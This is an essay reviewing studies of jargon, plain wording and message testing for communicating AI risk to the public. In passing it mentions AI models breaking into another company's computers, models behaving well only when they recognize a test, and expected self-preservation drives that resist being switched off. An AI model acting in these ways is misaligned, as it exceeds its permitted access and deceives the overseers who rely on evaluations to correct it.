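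After each paragraph, participants rated its processing fluency, meaning how easy it felt to take in, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without. Interpreting this 0.70-point gap requires knowing how much readers' ratings vary. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical reader's rating falls from the average, was 1.11 in the jargon group, 0.90 in the plain group, and about 1.01 for the two combined.

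d = (5.27 − 4.57) / 1.01 ≈ 0.69

A difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is medium to large by the usual conventions in psychology. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the plain version would report an easier time than a randomly chosen reader of the jargon version about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if jargon had no effect.

Some of this gap was almost inevitable, because one of the statements participants rated was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me." It's more surprising that definitions didn't help. About half of the jargon readers could hold the mouse over an underlined term to see the plain version's wording, but they found the text just as hard as those who couldn't. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon makes reading feel difficult even when people can find out what the words mean.

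That conclusion is a little too strong. The article doesn't report how many readers looked at the definitions, and opening ten pop-up boxes in three sentences would be tiresome even for someone who learned a lot from them. Explaining each term in the same sentence might work better. The definitions also had one benefit. People with access to them supported the technologies slightly more, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale.

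### From hard reading to perceived danger

The researchers theorized that difficult reading is unpleasant and that people blame the unpleasantness on the subject instead of the wording. Readers would start to argue with the text in their heads or feel pressured by it, which the researchers call motivated resistance to persuasion. These readers would then see the technology as riskier and support it less.

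Bullock and colleagues estimated each step. Plain wording raised ease by 0.73 points in this calculation. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each extra point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk. Multiplying the three gives the effect of plain wording on perceived risk by this route:

0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11

A drop of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The article calls the effect large, but this refers to the whole model, which explains 20% of the variation in risk ratings. That 20% includes the link between resistance and perceived risk, which would exist however the text was worded.

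The researchers are also unsure whether the chain is causal. They randomly assigned the wording, so they can be confident that it changed how easy the reading felt. But they couldn't randomly assign resistance, and somebody who already thinks robot surgeons are dangerous will probably argue with a paragraph about how well they work. The order of the questions makes this harder to rule out, because participants rated risk straight after each paragraph but reported their resistance, the supposed cause, only at the end.

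They didn't measure comprehension either. The results are about how reading felt, and a reader can find a text hard and still understand it.

### Feeling unqualified

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) separately reports what the same participants said about themselves. Those who had read jargon said they were less interested in science, less informed about it, less good at it and less qualified to discuss it than those who had read plain language. The researchers think that people take how easy or hard a text is to read as evidence about themselves, so the experience of reading a paragraph may affect whether they see themselves as a science person.

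Defining the jargon made no difference here either. "They already feel like that this message isn’t for them," Hillary Shulman said, quoted in Social Science Space's *Jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020).

This is probably the best experimental evidence that jargon shuts people out rather than just annoying them. But both papers draw on the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other. Participants also answered within minutes of reading, and any loss of confidence about science may fade within hours. The university's headline claim that jargon "kills people's interest" seems too strong for this evidence.

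Feeling unqualified is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has never heard of motion scaling is right to hesitate before judging whether it works, and readers of simplified science can become too confident (the easiness effect). The feeling does harm when it spreads to questions where expertise doesn't help. If Dahl was right that technical training doesn't make anyone better at choosing how much risk to accept, a person who leaves the discussion because of the term "motion scaling" also gives up their say in that choice, on which their opinion is as good as a surgeon's.

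### Jargon in warnings

In the 2019 experiment, readers who struggled with the paragraphs tended to see more danger. This doesn't show that jargon would help people warn the public about AI, because the paragraphs mainly introduced new technologies, and readers who resisted them were resisting something closer to promotion than a warning. Readers who resist a warning ought to end up seeing less danger.

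Shulman and Bullock (2020) used warnings in *Don't dumb it down*, though not about AI. Between March 24 and April 4, 2020, as American states were locking down, 393 people read about COVID-19, flood risk, or how the federal government handles emergencies. The main passage either contained 20 technical terms or replaced them with simpler wording. Jargon lowered ratings of how easy the passage was to read by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but had no detectable effect for COVID-19.

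Shulman and Bullock's explanation is that people will work through a difficult text if the subject is urgent enough. If so, jargon should matter less as people become more worried about AI, and the demand for jargon guides in September 2026 suggests that some readers were willing to make the effort. But they also point out that people might already have known the COVID-19 terms from the news. The experiment used only one set of texts for each topic, so it can't separate the effects of urgency and familiarity. The difference between COVID-19 and floods, the two actual dangers, also fell just short of statistical significance.

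The effects on belief are harder to interpret. For emergency policy, the difficulty that jargon caused went with lower ratings of the message's credibility, by 0.22 points, and of the risk to society, by 0.14. That is what one would expect if readers were resisting a warning. But among readers who found the text equally easy, those who had the jargon version rated it 0.35 points more credible and the risk 0.33 points higher. Adding the two effects gives

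credibility: 0.35 − 0.22 = +0.13

perceived risk: 0.33 − 0.14 = +0.19

Both sums are also positive for floods and COVID-19. The paper's estimates therefore imply that, on these two measures, jargon made the warnings slightly more convincing overall, although Shulman and Bullock report in the abstract that it reduced persuasion for the two less urgent topics. The sums are rough, because they come from a model in which the boost from jargon is the same for every topic, and Shulman and Bullock didn't test the totals. Jargon may provide this boost by making a source sound knowledgeable. Removing it from a warning may not always make more people believe the warning.

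For emergency policy, the difficulty that jargon caused was associated with readers giving a higher estimate, by 0.29 points, of how badly the threat would affect them personally, but a lower estimate of how badly it would affect society. The researchers had predicted that both estimates would fall.

Some technical words may hardly put readers off. In 2024, researchers gave 209 people a news story about a trial of a lung cancer drug, with or without terms for research methods, such as "random assignment", "causality" and "ecological validity". On average, readers found the two versions about equally easy, perhaps because many people meet such words at school. Liberals found the jargon version harder, by 0.56 points. Conservatives found it 0.27 points easier, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers speculated that conservatives place more value on doing their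 own research and so feel more confident with its vocabulary. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, and the study used a small sample and a single article, so the evidence is too weak to justify writing separate AI warnings for liberals and conservatives.

### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

Jargon can also keep readers out of a debate in a less obvious way, by pleasing them. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular answer in plain words was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The jargon version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

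Other participants read minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, or complete ones, which went through each step from cause to effect. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or put it in place of plain words. Participants then rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, from 1 to 7. This is how jargon changed the average ratings:

| Explanation | How the jargon came in | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
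|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Added | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It generally made explanations harder to follow, except when the researchers merely added it to a circular one. The Ohio State paragraphs used jargon in place of plain words to describe how each technology worked, so their results fit the lower rows of the table. Shulman later wrote a commentary on these findings with Todd Rogers, *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025).

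Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. To test this, they asked participants how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made people see fewer gaps in it, which accounted for much of why they found it more satisfying.

To check whether readers were learning something from the terms, the researchers made up meaningless ones. In an explanation of why rotting food produces greenhouse gases, for example, they replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis". Readers still found circular explanations more satisfying with the invented jargon than without it. So did other participants who saw circular explanations laid out as social media posts.

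Jargon may have made circular explanations more satisfying partly by making the source seem more expert, but that can't be the only reason. It also made the source of complete explanations seem more expert, and those explanations didn't become more satisfying.

This effect might also occur with AI terms, though nobody seems to have tested that. Suppose someone asks why a very capable AI would harm people and hears, "Because it might be misaligned." That roughly means "Because it might do things nobody wanted." Most people who heard the plain version would ask why the AI would do that, but people who heard "misaligned" might assume they had been given the reason and stop asking. If so, surveys that ask people whether jargon puts them off would miss the effect, because these listeners would be content with the answer.

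The illusion is easy to weaken. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required information missing from the circular explanation. In another, they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, and their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon then fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with plain circular ones rose slightly. Among 374 participants who wrote good explanations, only 22% of those who had read jargon used any. A speaker would probably learn more by asking an audience to explain "misaligned" back than by asking whether everybody understood.

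It isn't entirely foolish to be satisfied by jargon, since readers may reasonably suppose that somebody understands the term. In several of the experiments, jargon also made readers more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo expect weaker effects in people who doubt that the jargon is legitimate. There may be many such people in AI, where critics accuse companies of hype.

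Technical terms and complicated writing can also have opposite effects. In *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, Hansford and Coe (2019) varied the wording of two US Supreme Court decisions. Complex language lowered acceptance of the less divisive decision, but legal terminology raised acceptance. A court may gain authority by using legal terms, as long as people can follow the sentences. It is unknown whether a government AI institute would gain anything from using technical terms.

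### Who knows the AI terms

How much AI jargon puts people off depends on which terms they already know, and that changes over time. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They gave each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten products used that technology. Among people given "AI", 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars. Most didn't think Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or recommendations on Netflix and Amazon used AI, although all of these products did.

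Some participants were probably not paying attention, since only 68% of those who saw "robotics" thought that industrial robots used it. People also tend to stop calling something AI once it becomes ordinary. These figures are now out of date, but another result from the survey is still useful. Over 80% of participants agreed that the technology needed careful management, and it made no detectable difference whether the question asked about "AI", "robots" or both. So people who misjudged what the term covered still had an opinion about how to treat the technology. That opinion was easy to hold, though, as few people would say that a new technology should be managed carelessly.

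More recently, it turned out that many AI experts don't know the vocabulary of AI safety either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. For each of several terms, Field counted those who had never heard of it or had only heard of it:

- 33% for the alignment problem
- 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people
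- 63% for instrumental convergence, the thesis about shared intermediate goals
- 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

In the survey's results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by giving this as the share who "had heard of" it. The experts weren't simply unfamiliar with technical language, although 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, or had only heard of them. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case unfamiliarity would be more common than the survey found.

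So AI safety jargon can be unfamiliar to a machine learning researcher, much as it is to a voter. The terms separate a fairly small group of specialists from nearly everyone else, including many of the people building the systems, which weakens the idea that they divide experts from the public.

Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the literature. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and are concerned with the danger as part of their job. Field also gave participants one of four short texts to read, including a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment and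 a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed participants' opinions much.

A more encouraging survey result for plain language is that 51% of the experts agreed that "self-preservation and control drives" will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Since only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, some of them must have accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing what the term meant. They may not have accepted the reasoning behind it, because the survey statement didn't explain why such drives would arise.

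### Jurors, employees and citizens

Jurors make a public decision about evidence that someone else has written, so they are a better comparison for AI policy than people paid to read about bioprinting. University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) describes an experiment by Olivia Bullock, who also led the 2019 study. More than 1,000 people imagined serving on a jury and read testimony in a fraud case, in either legal or everyday language. Those who found the testimony harder to follow were more likely to vote guilty, felt less confident in their performance, and trusted the courts less. Bullock again attributes this to people misplacing their discomfort, this time by blaming the defendant.

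The translations may have caused part of this. Braccia, in *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, lists some of the paired terms and describes the information in the two versions as identical. But "fraudulent conveyances" became "debt transfers", which drops the accusation of fraud. A juror could reasonably find the jargon version more incriminating for that reason, even without feeling any discomfort.

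Braccia, a law teacher and former prosecutor, made the same kind of slip in court. When police officers testified that a suspect "alighted from the vehicle", Braccia would ask, "You mean he ran away from the car?" Jurors enjoyed this, but "alighted" only means that the suspect got out. The study puzzled Braccia for a different reason, which was that if jargon favors conviction, a prosecutor should leave it untranslated. Braccia answers that confused jurors may be briefly suspicious but are harder to persuade overall. This is plausible, but it rests on courtroom experience rather than an experiment.

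Some evidence suggests that plain language also helps jurors do their job. In a doctoral dissertation, Vega (2024) found that plainer jury instructions improved comprehension and confidence as well as ease. The comprehension result is the important addition because the Ohio State researchers hadn't measured comprehension.

Bullock and Bisbey (2025) found in *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* that jargon made employees less confident and less inclined to seek information. According to ExpertFile's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds*, older workers in the study had more trouble with the jargon but were more likely to intend to ask about it, while younger workers were less likely to ask or to share what they knew. If citizens are similar, the people who struggle most with a document aren't necessarily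 the least likely to ask about it.

In all these experiments, people rated their feelings, stated intentions or gave hypothetical verdicts, which is still far from taking part in AI policy debate. None of the researchers measured whether jargon stopped anyone from writing to a representative, commenting on a draft rule or going to a public meeting. Most participants were also paid to keep reading. At home they could have stopped at a word like "escheatment", so the experiments may understate how many readers jargon loses. They could just as well overstate its importance for policy, since most people never comment on draft rules, however they are written.

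The organizers of the next citizens' panel on AI could gather some evidence on whether jargon puts non-experts off, at almost no extra cost. They could send 7,000 letters, as the Swiss organizers did, with a randomly chosen half describing the topic in AI specialists' terms and the other half using everyday words. If about 10% of the recipients replied, as in Switzerland, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two percentage points between the two groups' reply rates.

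## What readers understand from plain descriptions

Plain wording makes a text feel easier to read and may make readers feel more qualified to discuss the subject, but neither feeling proves that they have learned anything. Someone who hears "AI could kill everyone" understands every word, but may not know how it would happen or how likely the speaker thinks it is. For more than a decade, psychologists in Germany have studied one form of this problem, the easiness effect, in which simplified science makes lay readers too confident in their own judgment.

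### The easiness effect

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports the original experiments, in which people read short arguments for medical claims. Some versions used many technical terms, and others used familiar words instead. People who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own verdict more and felt less need to ask an expert. But the familiar words didn't make the medicine any simpler. For example, a reader who learns that an enzyme is a kind of protein still can't tell whether it causes a disease.

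*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment in which Lisa Scharrer's team asked 73 Germans to advise an imaginary friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each participant read four real articles, two written for medical readers and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Participants agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, and were less likely to say they needed an expert after reading them. Scharrer's team suggested that simplified accounts may leave readers thinking they have "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

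Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected to the small sample of 73 people. The objection is fair, but every participant read both kinds of article, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one would expect from a sample that size. A bigger problem is that a tabloid story and a medical digest differ in much more than vocabulary. People may have agreed with the tabloid because it left out details that would have made them doubt it.

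Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, asked whether the effect also occurs when people already have an opinion. They recruited 43 German students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four short texts, two blaming human activity and two blaming the sun or the Earth's orbit, with one of each pair in easy words and the other full of technical terms. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

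| Cause in the text | Wording | Agreement before reading | Agreement after reading | Credibility of the author | Trust in own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | 5.40 | 4.56 |
| Human | Difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | 3.95 | 3.51 |
| Natural | Easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| Natural | Difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 3.05 |

Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording matters only for claims that readers already accept. The last two columns support this, but the agreement ratings support it much less. When the claim was that humans were to blame, agreement stayed about the same with easy wording and fell by 0.51 points with difficult wording, an advantage of 0.56 for easy wording. When the claim was that nature was to blame, agreement rose by 0.53 with easy wording and 0.07 with difficult wording, an advantage of 0.46. Easy wording therefore helped false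 claims almost as much as true ones, although with 43 people these figures are rough. If the same holds for AI, plain language should help bad arguments as well as good ones, whether they are warnings or reassurances.

Scharrer and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael, in which simple language made people more favorable to policies that fit their politics but more hostile to policies that didn't. A clear summary of an AI bill could therefore help opponents understand it while also hardening their opposition.

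The easiness effect is hard to get rid of. Researchers have tried warning readers that a topic was complex or controversial, attributing the text to an unreliable source, and adding fact-checkers' labels, but none of this removed the effect entirely. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reports another attempt, by psychologists at the University of Cologne. They turned four psychology papers into short cartoons, using either the original abstract or a plain summary as the script, and showed them to 179 students. Plain wording raised the average credibility rating from 4.56 to 5.16 on a seven-point scale, and students' confidence that they could evaluate the study from 3.11 to 3.52. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute cartoon explaining the easiness effect, but this made no detectable difference.

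Those results are less alarming than the theory. An average of 3.52 is still below the midpoint of the scale, so students who saw the plain version mostly doubted that they could evaluate the study. They also didn't become significantly more willing to decide without further information. People who have understood more can reasonably be somewhat more confident. The researchers collected only self-ratings and didn't measure how well the students judged the studies, so they couldn't show that the extra confidence was excessive.

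The largest test discussed here found no such harm. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) had 1,192 people read a text online with varying amounts of jargon. Participants then reported whether they agreed with it, how certain they were, whether they wanted to consult an expert, and what they thought of the author. The researchers were looking for a middle ground, with enough jargon to keep readers from overestimating themselves but not so much that they couldn't follow the text. They found no need for one, because avoiding jargon didn't produce the expected overconfidence or make the author seem less expert. It also made readers think better of the author's integrity and goodwill.

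This result deserves more weight than the smaller experiments, because studies with a few dozen people tend to overestimate the effects they find. Fick and colleagues tested the same idea with different materials, so the older results may still hold for other texts. But people who simplify carefully probably don't need to worry much about making readers overconfident. The result is also evidence against the idea that a warning needs technical terms to sound authoritative.

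### Do human-like words mislead readers?

Critics of phrases like "the AI lied" worry about a different misunderstanding, that readers will think the machine is something like a person. Human-like verbs can cause trouble in laws and contracts whether or not readers think this. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

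In a study run between January and May 2026, Americans answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered questions again. The articles covered either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Each set came in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

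The researchers compared 718 people on 13 measures, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favored little or no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risks, including a prediction that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the change in opinion about society was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. A single reading session could therefore change people's minds, and the content of the articles mattered more than the verbs.

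The experiment is less informative about the fear of losing control. The result on that question was inconclusive both for language models alone and for the articles about catastrophe, so even an explicit warning didn't clearly change what people thought about it. Participants had also spent years hearing that AI "thinks" and "learns", and eight pages without such words may be too few to undo that.

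Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine reading questions right. Each version of the language model articles had 200 readers, of whom 25 failed with the human-like wording and 38 without it. This is a small hint that human-like verbs may make a text easier to follow, but the difference could be due to chance, and there was no similar difference for the articles on recommendation systems.

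### How people think a chatbot works

Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, not knowledge of how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Nearly half (45%) said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Mishra (2026) analyzed the full data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly.

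People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write, with 39% correctly answering that it learns from huge amounts of text and 33% thinking that programmers had written rules for it. When asked about the term "hallucination", 51% knew that it means something the AI made up, but 21% took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind. A human-like term can therefore confuse people about what a machine does, even if it doesn't change their opinion of the machine.

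The database answer is an understandable mistake, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. TechSpot, citing a Pew Research Center survey, reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, mostly to search for information. Even when a chatbot searches the web, it composes the reply itself and can misreport what it found.

A plain explanation of why AI might be dangerous has to correct these beliefs before it gets to superintelligence. If programmers wrote an AI's rules, then behavior nobody intended is an ordinary bug, and someone can find the faulty line and fix it. If a chatbot only looks things up, it is hard to see why a better one would resist being switched off. García Martínez's line that AI is "grown, not built" addresses the belief about programmers, but people who think a chatbot looks things up also need to hear that it generates its answers as it goes.

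The survey's correct answer, "It guesses the next word," describes how a language model produces text, but it would make a poor warning. Few people who heard it would expect a model to break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face.

### Two readings of one sentence

Even technology experts can disagree about what a short sentence means. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had thought the statement put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panicking, and the headlines surprised him.

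Schneier decided he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", but the wording gives his reading some support. The drafters never directly assert that AI might cause extinction. They take the risk for granted and group it with other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics, and most pandemics leave many survivors. Campaigners who show lawmakers the list of signatories should remember that at least one signatory didn't believe what the list seems to prove.

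Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, had no doubt that the sentence was about extinction, but he wanted to know how extinction could happen. In an article republished as Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he complained that the signatories had offered "no tangible scenario". Of the eight kinds of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website, he could see only weaponization leading to extinction. He also recalled that at a Senate hearing two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had to be asked twice for his worst-case scenario and then spoke only of "significant harm to the world". *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed similar puzzlement with the words "I Don't Get It!"

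Evan Hubinger's wording, "AI could kill all humans", would have prevented Schneier's misunderstanding, but Cristianini needed at least a paragraph explaining how that could happen. Schneier presumably wouldn't have signed a statement worded that way, so the drafters gained at least one signature from the vaguer wording.

### What "unlikely" means to readers

The word "could" in Hubinger's sentence is also ambiguous, since it covers anything from a remote possibility to a probable event. Climate scientists have tried to solve a similar problem by defining their terms. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

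In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that Americans who read sentences from an IPCC report took terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Giving readers the IPCC's table of definitions did little to help. In 2014 Budescu's team found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

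Where the number appears seems to matter. Readers have to stop to consult a table elsewhere in the report, just as they had to stop for the pop-up definitions in the Ohio State paragraphs on surgical robots. Those definitions did not make the paragraphs any easier to read.

Speakers on either side of the AI debate can mislead people this way without meaning to. If a skeptic calls a 1% chance of extinction "very unlikely" and a listener takes that to mean 20%, the skeptic has made the danger sound 20 times greater than they believe it is. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for an AI catastrophe would count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. "An AI catastrophe is unlikely" and "The chance of an AI catastrophe may be as high as one in four" are both accurate reports of that estimate, but would give listeners very different impressions.

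When a speaker adds the number, people learn what the speaker believes but not whether the speaker has good grounds for it, which was Shendruk's complaint about p(doom). So an honest speaker would also say that the figure is a personal guess.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". This format works well for describing a face scanner that fails to recognize 3 out of 10 shoppers, but less well for the risk of extinction, because there is only one humanity rather than a group of ten.

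### Two tools for explaining AI risks

Edyta Bogucka's team at Nokia Bell Labs has built two tools that describe the risks of particular AI systems, such as errors and loss of privacy, and tested both with Americans. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) describes one of them, an interactive map of facial recognition. Each of the map's 138 dots stands for one use, from unlocking phones to tracking poachers, and clicking on a dot shows the risks, the benefits and some ways to reduce the risks. The team generated the uses with a language model because 40 people asked to think of some had come up with only 22 between them.

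Of 140 participants, half used the Atlas and half used a more conventional dashboard. In the Atlas group, 53% agreed that their tool had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% in the other group. The Atlas also scored higher for ease of use, at 68 out of 100 versus 50. These are self-ratings, so they don't measure how much anyone learned.

The study of the Impact Assessment Card is a better test, because participants had to use the card. It lists an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, benefits and risks in short phrases, along with where to complain. The researchers recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant used the card for one of two supermarket systems and a full-length report for the other. The systems were a checkout that recognizes customers' faces and a parking-lot camera that reads license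 plates.

Members of the public then emailed the company to ask it to remove the system or to thank it, and gave their reasons. The professionals emailed an ethics committee. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Average score with the report | Average score with the card |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
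| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

With the card, members of the public finished about a minute sooner and made an average of 2.34 arguments instead of 1.57. Some participants found the card too simple for a serious decision, but 70% of the members of the public preferred it to the report.

The card's better results can't be attributed to wording alone, because the card was also shorter and better laid out. Its text wasn't especially easy to read, with a reading level suited to 16- and 17-year-olds. The scoring may also have favored the card. Emails earned high marks for covering risks, benefits, data and safeguards, which are roughly the card's headings, so participants could have done well by following them in order. Still, writing a specific argument takes more understanding than ticking a box to say the text was clear.

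Members of the public who used the card scored higher than either group of professionals did with the report. But the card raised the professionals' scores more than the public's, and developers' lead over the public grew from 0.26 points with the report to 0.61 with the card.

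## Which plain messages about AI danger move people

The writer of a warning about AI may want to inform readers, persuade them, or get them to act. These aims are separate because readers can understand a warning without agreeing with it, and agree with it without acting on it. One text seldom does all three well.

Suppose a state senate is about to vote on a bill that would require outside experts to test every powerful AI model before its release. A leaflet meant to inform voters would explain what the testers would look for, how long testing might delay a release, and that a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. The leaflet would succeed if readers could explain the bill afterwards, even if they decided to oppose it. A leaflet meant to persuade them would probably leave out that last point about testing and say, "AI companies shouldn't mark their own homework." For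 people who already agree, the best message might be "The vote is on Thursday and your senator is undecided. Please call today." That message explains nothing about AI and wouldn't convert an opponent, but it gives supporters something to do before the vote.

People who test messages about AI danger mostly want to mobilize the public. The forum post *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an organization that would inform the public instead, by turning audience research into neutral material and training trusted people to use it.

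### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk), the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say openly that they want the public to demand rules on AI, so they looked for the message most likely to make people act, which may not be the one that informs them best.

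A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025 tested 18 messages of similar length to find out which would lead people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

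Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score each message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as most compelling 1,100 times and as least compelling 600 times, it would score about +0.14. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score 0.

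Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the mental health average. Without it, that theme scored about zero.

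Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is therefore an overstatement.

The method also can't show that a message fails. Each question has people pick one message as "most" compelling and one as "least", so the scores always average zero. Even if people had found all 18 messages highly compelling, some theme would still have come last. Trippenbach and colleagues can say that extinction was less compelling than jobs, but their conclusion that it is "ineffective" needs a comparison with people who saw no message. They also measured what people found compelling, not whether they acted on it. Their focus groups suggest that this matters, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought it was up to them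 to retrain.

### Three explanations that the test didn't examine

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fall flat.

- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes them defend the views they already hold and dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in ten years, but a person who expects the first year's increase to repeat will predict growth of only 11-fold. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own improvement therefore feels unrealistic.
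- People engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test examined none of these theories directly, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential", with no direct experimental evidence. Of the three, personal relevance fits the results best. The avoidance of death fits rather badly. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and those deaths seem to have made the theme of children more powerful. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death, beat messages about inequality.

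A simpler explanation is that people think AI is more likely to take their jobs than to kill everyone. If so, better evidence of the danger could change the ranking. A fixed aversion to thinking about death would be much harder to overcome. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest in a footnote that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

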